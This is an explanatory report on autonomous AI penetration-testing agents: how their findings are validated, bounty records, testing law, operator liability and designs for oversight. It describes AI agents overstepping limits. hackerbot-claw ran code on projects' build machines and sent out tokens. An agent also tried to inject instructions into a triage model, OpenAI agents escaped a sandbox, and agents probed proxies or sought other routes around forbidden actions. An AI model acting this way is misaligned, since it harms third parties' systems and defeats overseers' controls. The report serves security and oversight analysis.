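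NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* attributes XBOW's success to this kind of checking. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on the system, told an audience he had given them good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW acknowledges, however, that some validators use a language model.

Pentest-AI, an open-source testing tool, keeps a finding labelled as a candidate unless an independent check proves it. Verified findings come with the requests and responses that proved them.

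Such checks work much better for some flaws than others. Software can confirm that A read B's note, but not whether the owner meant colleagues on the same team to read each other's notes. An agent that reports an intended feature as a flaw wastes the owner's time, just as one that invents evidence does.

### What a usable report contains

A report's reader has to repeat the result without having watched the test, and may also need to tell the tester's traffic from an attacker's. A usable report on the flaw that lets A read B's note would contain the following.

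| Part | On the note service |
|---|---|
| System and permission | The web address, the time of the test and the scope entry that allows it |
| Flaw | A signed-in user can read another user's private note |
| Conditions | Two ordinary accounts with default settings |
| Steps | Every request in order, from saving B's note to reading it as A |
| Evidence | The response containing the marker, with session credentials removed |
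| Controls | B's sharing setting, and the repeat from a fresh browser |
| Consequence | What an attacker could read, and whether they would have to guess note numbers |
| Traces | The accounts and network addresses used, any data seen, and what the tester deleted afterwards |
| Limits | What the tester did not try, such as changing B's note |
| Suggested fix | Check who owns a note each time someone requests it |

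The steps and the evidence matter most, and some programmes now refuse reports that lack proof. The traces are easy to forget, but an owner who confirms the flaw will search the logs for anyone else who used it, and will need the traces to tell the tester's requests from an attack. The harness handles every request, so it can fill in the traces from its own log, which is more reliable than having the model list them from memory.

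The agent needs to take the most care when describing the consequence, because models tend to rate severity too high. "An attacker can read every note on the site" is a much larger claim than "A read one of B's notes". If note numbers are long and random, an attacker may have no practical way to find them, and the agent should include that in the report.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

XBOW's campaign is the best-documented large trial of this process on other people's services. The company first tested its agent on hacking exercises, including a set it wrote itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training. It then tested the agent on open-source projects, with access to the code. Customers were enthusiastic, but others asked how the agent would do in real production systems without the code. So the company entered it in bounty programmes on HackerOne, under the same conditions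 as any outside researcher.

In June 2025, XBOW announced that its agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. TechSpot reported that the agent's reputation score was nearly 25% higher than that of the closest human. In August, XBOW (2025) announced that the agent had also reached first place globally.

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time of the June announcement, and gives these outcomes:

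| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 158 |

Excluding the reports that still awaited a decision leaves 886. Lbath and colleagues' figure of 72% genuine fits these numbers if duplicates count, since fixed, accepted and duplicate reports add up to 641. Counting duplicates is reasonable when measuring precision, because a flaw is just as real if someone else reported it first. But an owner learns little from a duplicate, and 433 of the 886 reports, or 49%, described a real flaw that nobody had already reported.

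The 72% also reflects human review, because XBOW's security team checked the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company doesn't say how many findings its staff held back, so outsiders can't work out how often the agent was right on its own. XBOW's staff also closed most of the 36 "not applicable" reports themselves.

XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports went to programmes whose policies exclude flaws in third-party software or particular types of flaw. The flaws may well have been real, but the owners had already published rules against reporting them. An agent with perfect validators could therefore still waste an owner's time if it misreads the policy.

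The company writes that its agent needs "no human input" and that owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The first claim leaves out the people who curated the policies and reviewed the reports, and the company's own table of outcomes contradicts the second. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that outside specialists think running such an agent still takes some human work. NYU's notice of the result counts only 285 reported vulnerabilities, though its total may cover a different period or different programmes from the company's.

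Over the 90 days before the June post, owners rated 54 of XBOW's submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical. The submissions included a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto's software for remote access to company networks. Some critics told CyberScoop that the agent appeared to be collecting low-impact bugs and would probably struggle with more complex ones. The leaderboard does reward volume as well as severity. The ratings are evidence against the first criticism but not the second, because a severity rating measures the damage a flaw could do and not how hard it was to find.

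Thacker and JD's agent provides a more recent but smaller comparison, with 126 reported vulnerabilities. Owners had accepted or were still assessing 77 of them, had marked 35 as duplicates and had closed 14 as informative or not applicable. The agent's builders reported 88 of the 126 as high or critical. Owners had rejected 11% of the reports, compared with 28% of XBOW's 886, although they may have rejected some of the 77 later. About 60% of the agent's findings were still false after its internal review, so someone, presumably its builders, must have removed most of the false ones before the owners saw them.

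### PageBreak, an owner testing its own services

A company that tests its own websites can avoid many of these difficulties. Google announced in September 2026 that its product security team had built PageBreak, an agent that searches the company's web applications for flaws. Česáková (2026) reports in *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* that the agent began as a pilot in November 2025 and became a regular internal tool in January 2026. It has found more than 500 XSS flaws, some of them on sensitive domains.

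The agent looks for ways an attacker could reach dangerous behaviour and passes each hypothesis to a validator that contains no AI. For XSS, the validator inserts a prepared script and checks whether a browser runs it. 何 (2026), in *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞*, adds that the validator attacks a copy of the live application, so the test runs against working software without putting users at risk. Few outside testers can set up such a copy.

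One of the flaws shows why the copy matters. A Google address, apis.google.com, returned a script that included part of the visitor's request. A cache, which saves responses so that the server doesn't have to produce them again, treated requests that differed in that part as identical. According to Česáková, an altered script could therefore have reached other people. A careless test on the live site might have attacked real visitors by sending them the altered script. This type of flaw, which testers call cache poisoning, was among those that some programmes in XBOW's campaign excluded.

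Google reports almost no false alarms among the types of flaw that PageBreak can verify. This claim is credible because a script either runs in the browser or doesn't. The false-alarm rate doesn't account for flaws that the agent missed. Česáková notes that Google has published neither a full list of the affected applications nor a breakdown by severity.

PageBreak found only two flaws in applications built on Google's "high-assurance" web framework, a set of ready-made components designed to rule out common mistakes. Google takes this as confirmation that safe design works better than later repair. It probably is, but a proper comparison of the rates would need the number of applications tested. Other companies may struggle to copy PageBreak because it relies on Google's single repository for all its code and on its large internal scanning systems, which a start-up won't have. Google next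 plans to connect PageBreak to CodeMender, so that a proven flaw arrives with a proposed fix.

### What the agents miss

A validator influences what an agent finds as well as what it reports. XSS is well suited to automatic proof, and all the PageBreak findings that Google has counted publicly are XSS. Flaws that depend on the purpose of a service are harder to prove automatically. If a shop accepts the same discount code twice, every request looks normal and no script runs where it shouldn't. The agent has to infer that the owner meant the code to be used only once.

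Agents also miss flaws because they never look in the right place. In 2026 Eddie Zhang tested several AI-assisted methods on a flaw in phpIPAM, an open-source web application for managing network addresses. The flaw let someone with an account make the application load a file it shouldn't. No advisory, patch or article about the flaw was public at the time, so the models could not have learned the answer. The CVE Program published its catalogue entry, *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), on 4 July.

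According to PentesterLab, the scanner Semgrep missed the flaw, and Strix, an autonomous testing agent, also missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it on some attempts but not others. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the repository file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file.

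The successful method used about 120 million tokens, twice as many as the failed Strix run. Zhang could afford this because a local model costs little more than electricity. The same harness later found an unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours. The main comparison included only one known flaw, so it isn't enough to rank the tools in general. It does show that a long autonomous run isn't necessarily thorough, because an agent that chooses its own path can spend half a day on the wrong parts of a program.

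Zhang's remedy is hard to apply to a live service because it depends on having the source files. An outside agent can test every address and form it knows, once for each account, but it will miss any page it hasn't found. It also has less room to repeat tests, because each one reaches the owner's server and counts against the programme's traffic limit, whereas a local model can reread a file many times without affecting the service.

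## Who can give an agent permission to test

An operator can have a local model read source code on their own computer without anyone else's permission, but they need the owner's permission for any test that makes someone else's computer do something. It's easy to misjudge whose computer a test will reach. The law also protects testers less than the wording of many disclosure policies suggests.

### Whose computer runs the test

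| Test | Computers that run it | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Studying published code | The operator's own | The copyright holder's, usually through the software's licence |
| Testing a live service | The service owner's, and often a supplier's | That of everyone whose systems the test reaches |
| Triggering a public project's build system | The project's or a hosting company's, often holding the project's credentials | The maintainers', and the host's for any test of its own systems |

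Open-source licences let anyone copy, run and change the code, so an agent that studies the Linux kernel on its operator's machine already has the permission it needs. A commercial software licence may forbid customers to reverse-engineer the program, and US copyright law limits bypassing the program's access controls, though the Copyright Office has made an exemption for good-faith security research.

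A build system is a set of automated jobs that turn source code into a working program and test it. On GitHub, a job often starts when someone opens a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. The job runs on a machine that GitHub or the project provides and may have a token, which is a credential that lets the job change the repository.

Some projects set these jobs up badly. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) describes jobs that load the outsider's version of the code but run with the project's own privileges. Other jobs copy the name of a file or branch into a command, so a command written into the name will run. In either case, the outsider may be able to run a program on the project's build machine, with the project's credentials, before any maintainer has read the proposal.

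An agent can easily mistake such a test for the study of published code, because the repository is public, its licence allows copying, anyone is invited to propose a change, and no password is required. But the licence only lets people run the project's code on their own machines. It doesn't give them permission to run their own code on the project's machines. The invitation to propose changes covers the ordinary tests that follow a proposal, and no maintainer would take it to cover stealing the token.

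An agent can prove the same flaw harmlessly by testing a copy. Suppose the note service's code is in a public repository with a badly configured build job. The operator can copy the repository into their own account, give the copy a made-up token, and have the agent open its pull request there. If the job exposes the token, the agent has its proof. The only difference between this test and an attack may be the repository's name in one command, so the harness should check that name before the agent can open any pull request.

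### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has, even if the information is only somebody's private note. Intentionally causing damage by sending a program or command is a separate offence. The Act covers nearly every computer on the internet and has no exception for good intentions.

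The Act also does not define authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as a gate that is either up or down. A person either may enter a given part of a computer or may not, and a bad purpose doesn't make permitted entry a crime. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can bar entry or only a technical barrier can.

The limits in a bounty programme are mostly written rules. If an owner lets testers probe a site but bans scanners, a tester who runs a scanner breaks a rule without bypassing any technical barrier. Federal prosecutors would probably not charge that alone as exceeding authorised access, because a May 2022 Justice Department policy directs them to base such charges on limits set by code or configuration, not by terms of service. The tester could still lose the owner's promise not to sue.

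Under the 2022 policy, prosecutors should decline to charge someone who accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The person must have worked in a way designed to avoid harm, and must have used the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owners does not qualify.

This protection is narrow, because the policy guides only federal prosecutors. A state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law, and a company can sue under the federal Act if, for example, the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating counts towards the $5,000, so a company that hires a forensics firm could easily reach that amount even if the tester broke nothing. The policy also gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and the department can withdraw it without asking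 Congress.

The words about avoiding harm matter most to an operator planning a run. Configuring the harness beforehand to stop at the first proof of a vulnerability is good evidence that the work was designed to avoid harm. An instruction to get as far into the system as possible would be evidence against it.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes the offence depend on permission. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the offence fits an operator who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find. It fits less well if the operator honestly believed that the agent would keep to an approved list of targets, because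 then the operator did not know of any unauthorised access.

The 1990 Act, as passed, has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the government was working on one for researchers who find and report flaws within set safeguards. The drafting matters to agent operators because a defence based on what an individual researcher believed at the time might not help them if their agent finds a flaw on a system that no person had considered.

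Belgium gives testers a firmer promise. Its law lets people look for flaws without the owner's prior consent, and they commit no offence if they meet several conditions:

- They act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm.
- They do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw.
- They send a first notice to the organisation and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours.
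- They publish nothing without the Centre's agreement.

For some sensitive bodies, such as the police and the intelligence services, a tester needs written agreement first.

An agent could meet these conditions, though the deadlines would put pressure on its operator. If an agent finds forty possible flaws on a Friday night, someone has to sort them and send the notices over the weekend, or let the agent send them unread. The law also can't protect a tester from another country's courts. A service with a Belgian address may keep its data in Ireland, and an agent that looks only at web addresses wouldn't detect this.

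### What programme rules grant and withhold

Given these gaps, most testers rely on the owner's published rules. The US health department's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is typical. If a tester makes a good-faith effort to comply, the department "will consider your research to be authorized". Because this permission depends on effort, an honest mistake need not cancel it. With an agent, the operator has to make much of that effort before the run, by reading the policy and building its limits into the harness. An operator who skipped the policy would have trouble showing good faith, even if the agent had read it.

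Permission usually covers only listed systems and certain purposes and methods. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, offers model wording in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*. The wording allows testing for the "sole purpose" of telling the organisation about a vulnerability, and recommends that testers use their own test accounts or get the account holder's explicit permission. The two-account test on the note service would follow the recommendation on accounts. An operator who also wants a story for the company's website may not meet the "sole purpose" condition.

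Some policies also specify when testers must stop. MCC, a US agency that funds development abroad, requires them to stop and notify it immediately once they confirm that a flaw exists or encounter any sensitive data.

A company can publish a disclosure policy that permits no testing. diostatus, a site that grades large companies' policies, quotes one from the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group that accepts reports of flaws but prohibits penetration testing and "active vulnerability scanning or testing". People can report a flaw they come across while using the website, but they may not search for one. An agent that treats the existence of a disclosure policy as permission to test would therefore violate this one.

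Rules on automation vary more than rules on scope. GitHub allows automated tools if they keep traffic modest. The consulting firm AlixPartners opens all of its subdomains to testing but prohibits large automated scans, and it warns that it may take legal action if tests harm its systems. An agent whose harness checks only the list of domains could therefore break the rules while staying in scope.

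It isn't clear how such a clause applies to an agent that sends a few well-chosen requests an hour. The agent complies if the owner only wants to limit load on its servers, but not if the owner wants a person behind each test. The wording dates from when automated tests were nearly always large. An operator in doubt should ask the owner by email and keep the reply.

Other clauses govern the reports. MCC tells testers not to submit a high volume of low-quality reports. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a badly run agent would break it. HackerOne's policy on automated tools led XBOW to have its staff check each finding before submission. A programme may let an agent test alone but require a person to take responsibility for its reports. Permission to automate testing doesn't include permission to automate reporting, so an operator needs to look for rules on both.

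### CodeWall and McKinsey's chatbot

In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall announced that its agent had broken into Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that the agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey, citing its public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Then, the company writes, "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it". A person therefore made the choice, although the case became known as one in which an AI had picked its own victim. That person had the chance to read McKinsey's policy or write to its security team before the agent began.

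CodeWall says that no person took part in the break-in itself. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points to the platform, 22 of which required no login. One of them built database commands from text supplied by visitors, so a visitor could insert their own commands. Within two hours, CodeWall writes, the agent could read and change the entire production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts.

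McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the flaw was real and reports a fix within hours. The extent of the access is less certain. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a personal commentary on the case, points out that CodeWall never showed whether its agent retrieved those records or only counted them. McKinsey and an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true, particularly since McKinsey's finding concerns client data and CodeWall also describes reading individual employees' search histories.

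CodeWall has not shown that it had permission. It cites McKinsey's disclosure policy, but the commentary found no confirmation that Lilli's production systems were in scope, and argues that such a policy is not "blanket authorization to enumerate a production database". UnitedHealth's policy shows that a company can accept vulnerability reports without giving permission to test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records the case as unauthorised access. McKinsey seems to agree, since its statement refers in passing to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party".

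The agent's conduct after it gained access would be a problem even if Lilli was in scope. CodeWall describes the testing as "verification-only" and limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its impact. But after the first real employee identifier appeared, the agent measured the database and combined the flaw with a second one. A rule like MCC's would have required it to stop at that identifier. Allowing an agent to determine a flaw's impact sets no clear stopping point, because it can always look at another table.

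CodeWall mentions the disclosure policy as a way "to keep within guardrails". A better guardrail would have been a harness that required the line of the policy that names the system, and sent nothing without it.

### hackerbot-claw and the build systems

The other case began in late February 2026, when a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw started opening pull requests on well-known projects. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. That description is the account's own, so outsiders can't be sure how much a person steered it, but the attacks are well documented. On 1 March, the Open Source Security Foundation, for which Robinson wrote, warned that the campaign had compromised several prominent projects.

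Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, one of the targets, retrieved the account's activity log. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues in nine repositories from 27 February to 2 March. Sharma, whose company sells protection for build systems, says the activity began on 21 February. His counts of the projects where the account managed to run code vary from four to six out of seven.

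The results varied widely between projects. At Datadog, the account hid a command in a file name, and a build job ran it. The account then added a branch with a harmless change. Datadog's settings kept the account away from the main code, and the company found no exposed secrets. At awesome-go, a popular list of software, the account tried six times over 18 hours and obtained a token with permission to change the repository.

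Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the worst damage. The attack on its build system exposed a powerful token, and 19 minutes later someone used it to deface the project's front page with a message saying that the token was now revoked and the owner was safe. According to Sharma's summary of Aqua's account, whoever held the token also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious file in a marketplace for editor extensions.

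The security firm Upwind guesses in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* that this was research, with a tester probing the ecosystem's resilience. That would fit the jokes and the harmless change at Datadog, but it fits the deleted releases badly unless someone else got hold of the token. Whether or not it was research, the agent needed permission for some of what it did. It could read every project's build configuration without asking anyone, and it could have tested each flaw on a copy with a made-up token. Instead it ran its own program on the projects' build machines and sent at least one real credential to an outside server. Even a well-meaning researcher would have needed the maintainers' consent for that, and would have struggled to argue that it was done in a manner designed to avoid harm.

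Hackerbot-claw is the clearer breach of the two. CodeWall can point to a policy that might, on a generous reading, have covered its test. Maintainers who accept pull requests from strangers do not give testers a comparable basis for claiming permission.

### Who answers for an agent's act

An agent can't pay damages or stand trial, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. Happe and colleagues compare the operator to someone who acts through a representative. Whoever delegates authority to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, and can never shift all of that responsibility to the developer of the model or the harness. They assume that the model has no hidden backdoor and the harness no hidden malicious instructions, since in either case the operator might also be a victim.

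The argument is strong because the operator makes most of the choices that matter. The operator decides whether to run the agent, which tools to give it, and whether to pick the target or let the agent pick. Happe and colleagues also discuss a broader theory from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default assigns full responsibility to everyone who causally contributed to a harm, whatever they intended. Under this theory, a developer can't escape responsibility by blaming its customers. Taken alone, though, the theory is too broad to guide a court, since it would start by holding the author of a small tool as responsible as the person who used it to attack a hospital.

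The main objection is that nobody can predict what a model will do. Happe and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the maker of a testing tool builds in the best available safeguards to keep the agent in scope. Later, a user swaps in a more capable model, which gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Blaming the maker would mean judging an old decision by later knowledge. The maker still helped cause the harm, but the case for calling the maker culpable is weak.

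The objection excuses the operator much less. In the thought experiment, the operator often swaps the model and could have tested the new combination on a private system first. The operator has a better excuse if the provider upgrades the model without notice, though a harness can lock the model's version or pause when it changes. The excuse also weakens with time, because an operator can hardly claim now that nobody expects an agent to leave its permitted systems.

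An operator can foresee that an agent might attack the wrong server without knowing which one. One foreseeable cause is hidden instructions. Hackerbot-claw also opened issues at Datadog containing text meant to take control of the AI model that sorted them. That model refused, but Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6. A testing agent constantly reads web pages written by strangers, and any of them could contain an instruction to attack another site. Even without knowing which page will contain one, an operator can anticipate the risk and restrict where the agent may send requests.

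Criminal liability requires more than foresight. Under the US Act, a person must have intended the access. Someone who orders an agent to break into a named company intends that access, just as if they had typed the commands. But if the agent strays, perhaps nobody intended to access the computer it reached, and carelessness isn't enough for the offence. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the intent requirement breaks down when an agent acts autonomously. Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". Legislators would have to decide whether operators are liable for every intrusion or only for those that reasonable care would have prevented.

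On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, and over other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which lets a state act against conduct that endangers the public. Neither kind of claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

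The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out the protections its public models have, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. Bonta wants the court to restrain the company's practices, restore money people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

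In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but also describes models that "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible if the state means that OpenAI could foresee an escape without knowing its target or method. On that reading, the models' unpredictability is a reason for stronger containment and does not excuse the containment failure. The state still has to prove what OpenAI knew and when.

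OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is an awkward defence, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says that it has since published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

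Even a clear win for California would leave many questions about authorised testing unanswered. OpenAI developed the models, ran the evaluation and controlled the environment, so the court doesn't need to divide the blame. The case would be harder if a bounty hunter rented a model from one company and ran it in another company's harness. If that agent strayed from a permitted site to a third party's, the hunter would be the obvious person to sue but probably the least able to pay.

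## Four views of how much oversight the agents need

A court can decide who pays after an agent exceeds its authorisation, but operators and owners have to decide on oversight before the agent starts. The people who build these agents, study them or receive their reports favour four different arrangements, and several of them sell the one they recommend. Some would let an agent run unattended as long as software limits what it can reach. Others want a person to approve what it does or sends. Some think the owner of the software being tested should run the search, or at least ask for it. Others would control who gets the strongest models.

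### Unattended agents inside software limits

The makers of autonomous testers put little trust in written instructions that tell an agent to stay on one website, because everything else the model reads also influences its actions, and the model may misidentify the site it is on. XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* uses the slogan "Safety is not a prompt." XBOW does give its agents such instructions, which it calls soft scoping, but it relies on hard scoping, which blocks forbidden actions regardless of what the model has concluded.

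XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible* describes how all of an agent's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. If the agent tries to look up a site that isn't on the approved list, the proxy blocks the lookup, which prevents a connection. XBOW fixes the list at launch, and the agent cannot add to it. The customer can also put individual pages of an approved site off limits, such as the one that deletes an account. Other software pauses the test if the site stops responding or locks the agent out, so the agent doesn't decide whether to continue.

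An agent testing the note service might follow a link to the storage company's own site, but the proxy would block it. In *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*, Shah writes of a competing product that "we don't rely on prompts or humans for scope enforcement". Software can be stricter about scope than traditional testing, which relies on contracts, briefings and the testers' self-discipline. A human tester who follows a link onto the wrong company's system usually learns of it later from the logs, whereas if one of Aikido's agents makes the same mistake, the request fails.

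Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues that a person watching over the agent would soon stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports what he told The Register. He bases his argument on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects the same of people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions. He says they begin well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

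This could easily happen on the note service. The person approving requests sees hundreds of them, each for a note identified by its number. A request that opens a stranger's note differs from a legitimate one by a single digit. Somebody on their three-hundredth approval would probably let it through, but a program that checks the number against a list of test notes would block it.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that the agent acted on behalf of a named employee. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, whether or not anyone approved the step. Amazon combines this with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent and a narrower set for each task.

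His evidence against approval is an analogy, and he offers no measurements of people approving agents' actions. The analogy is also weaker than it seems, because a hospital with too many false alarms can reduce the alarms and keep the nurses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, draws roughly that conclusion in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. It says approval of every action becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", so people should decide only on actions with serious consequences. It advises companies to record the agent's recommendations, the person's decisions and the outcomes, and to give the agent more freedom in one type of operation at a time as the record improves.

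Fixed limits can become inadequate as a task proceeds. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, comments on the July evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a judgement made once, at the start, although new risks arise during a long task. An agent that finds a password halfway through a test can do things that nobody considered when setting the limits. Alabi wants each such change to prompt a review of what the agent can do and whether it should continue.

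Makers can reply that the agent cannot reach a site off the list, whatever it has found. That protects other companies' systems but does little to protect the approved site itself, where the password may open the administrator's pages. For that case, XBOW uses a second model to check each proposed action without access to the agent's reasons for it. The company maintains that the agent cannot persuade or bypass this second model, but nobody can guarantee that of a language model. AWS wants controls outside the agent because language models cannot reliably enforce a boundary, and the same reasoning applies to a model used as a guard. A separate guard without access to the agent's reasons should still catch many mistakes.

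XBOW also concedes that a determined agent will probe the proxy and the sandbox along with everything else. Brandwine describes similar behaviour at Amazon, where an agent that learns it has no permission to delete a database looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent why the action was forbidden, for example that it would disrupt a live service. So even the advocates of outside limits rely partly on instructions.

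### A person's approval outside the test-bed

Happe and colleagues reach the opposite recommendation from their argument that agents loosen three limits at once, on behaviour, impact and users.

An agent's behaviour is unpredictable because it may act differently on two runs of the same task. It may then generate a made-up reason for what it did. Replacing the model also makes any earlier safety review outdated.

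The impact is open-ended because an agent has no particular target. Someone who writes an ordinary exploit knows which flaw it uses, and can warn the owner and hold the exploit back until there is a fix. Because an agent may find a way into almost anything, its developer has no specific owner to warn.

Professional testers used to spend years in training, where they learned the ethics of the trade along with its methods. A user who rents a model by the token skips that training. Happe and colleagues call the result a "capability-ethics gap", and add that such a user often lacks the skill to judge what the agent has produced.

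When an older tool loosened one of the three limits, the other two compensated. A network scanner can have catastrophic effects on the fragile equipment in a power plant, but few people can get into a power plant, and the rules of the engagement limit those who do. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, let many more people carry out attacks, but its makers had selected every exploit and a person still chose the target. Happe and colleagues argue that nothing can compensate when all three limits disappear at once.

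They therefore want a person in the loop whenever an agent acts outside a contained test-bed. They think researchers should establish this as a norm now, before careless "vibe-hacking" becomes ordinary, and that governments should require it of companies already subject to security rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, similarly advises buyers that these systems "must not be fully autonomous" and should have an emergency stop and mandatory approval for ambiguous or high-risk steps.

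Having a person approve each step only partly addresses the problem. A competent person who reads each step does limit the agent's behaviour and its impact. But part of the diagnosis is that many operators are no longer competent, and a novice who approves a command without understanding it only delays it. Happe and colleagues cite research showing that people conform to an AI's judgement, and warn that operators may approve destructive actions for that reason. They agree with Brandwine about how people behave, but he concludes that approval won't work, while they call for better training and for interfaces that make an agent's plans easier to check.

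They also concede that approval is "a safety measure, not a security one". It lets a well-meaning operator prevent an accident, but a criminal can approve every attack. A rule that requires approval therefore slows down honest testers but not attackers. They reply that governments can enforce such a rule on regulated companies, which would give vendors a commercial reason to build approval into their products. Accidents are also reason enough for some control when they damage a company that never agreed to a test.

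According to The Next Web, IBM wants human accountability at every stage of an AI system's development and calls the human in the loop a form of "liability laundering". Like IBM, AWS worries that the blame lands on approvers whose position set them up to fail. Someone who had two seconds to review a request, with three hundred more waiting, did not really make the decision recorded under their name.

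The practical answer is to ask for fewer approvals. Rapid7, a security company, has built an agent whose software checks every action against the authorised scope, then classifies each proposed test as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. Only destructive and ambiguous tests need a person's approval. This keeps the requests rare enough to read, but it relies heavily on the classification, because a person never sees a harmful test that the software labels non-destructive. Opening a stranger's note, for example, destroys nothing but still breaches their privacy.

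Requiring human approval for reports is easier to defend than requiring it for actions. A test may take a thousand requests but end in one report, and holding that report for a day doesn't harm anyone's server. The reviewer can also rerun the proof instead of guessing what a command will do. Large campaigns still produce more findings than people can check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names human capacity to assess, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck in the company's scan of open-source software.

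### A search that the owner runs or asks for

People who think outsiders should do less of the searching start from that bottleneck. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI discovery "seems to help most where the fix is made", and argue that finding flaws may no longer be what limits defenders. In the programmes they compared, maintainers left unfixed most of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, while three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Software companies' disclosures of flaws in their own code also grew faster in 2026 than those of outside finders. Because these companies have always had access to their code, Lbath and colleagues take the faster growth to suggest that owners have gained the most from the new tools.

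There are good reasons to expect this. An owner knows which odd behaviour is intentional, has the tests, can release the repair and needs nobody else's permission.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that outsiders send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. They also recommend that bounty programmes and funders pay for review and repair ahead of further findings. They describe this advice as a deduction that has not been tested against the public records. The programmes they compared also differed in their targets and in the severity and validity of their reports, so the low rate of fixes for bulk reports may have causes other than who did the searching.

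Maintainers have asked for different kinds of control over the flow of reports. Some told Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write fixes, and others asked it to send findings at once without further assessment. Anthropic says companies using its scanning product fix flaws faster than open-source projects do, largely because the companies are fixing their own code, while the projects depend on volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying bounties because of a flood of bad AI-written reports, but according to Happe and colleagues they then started using AI tools themselves.

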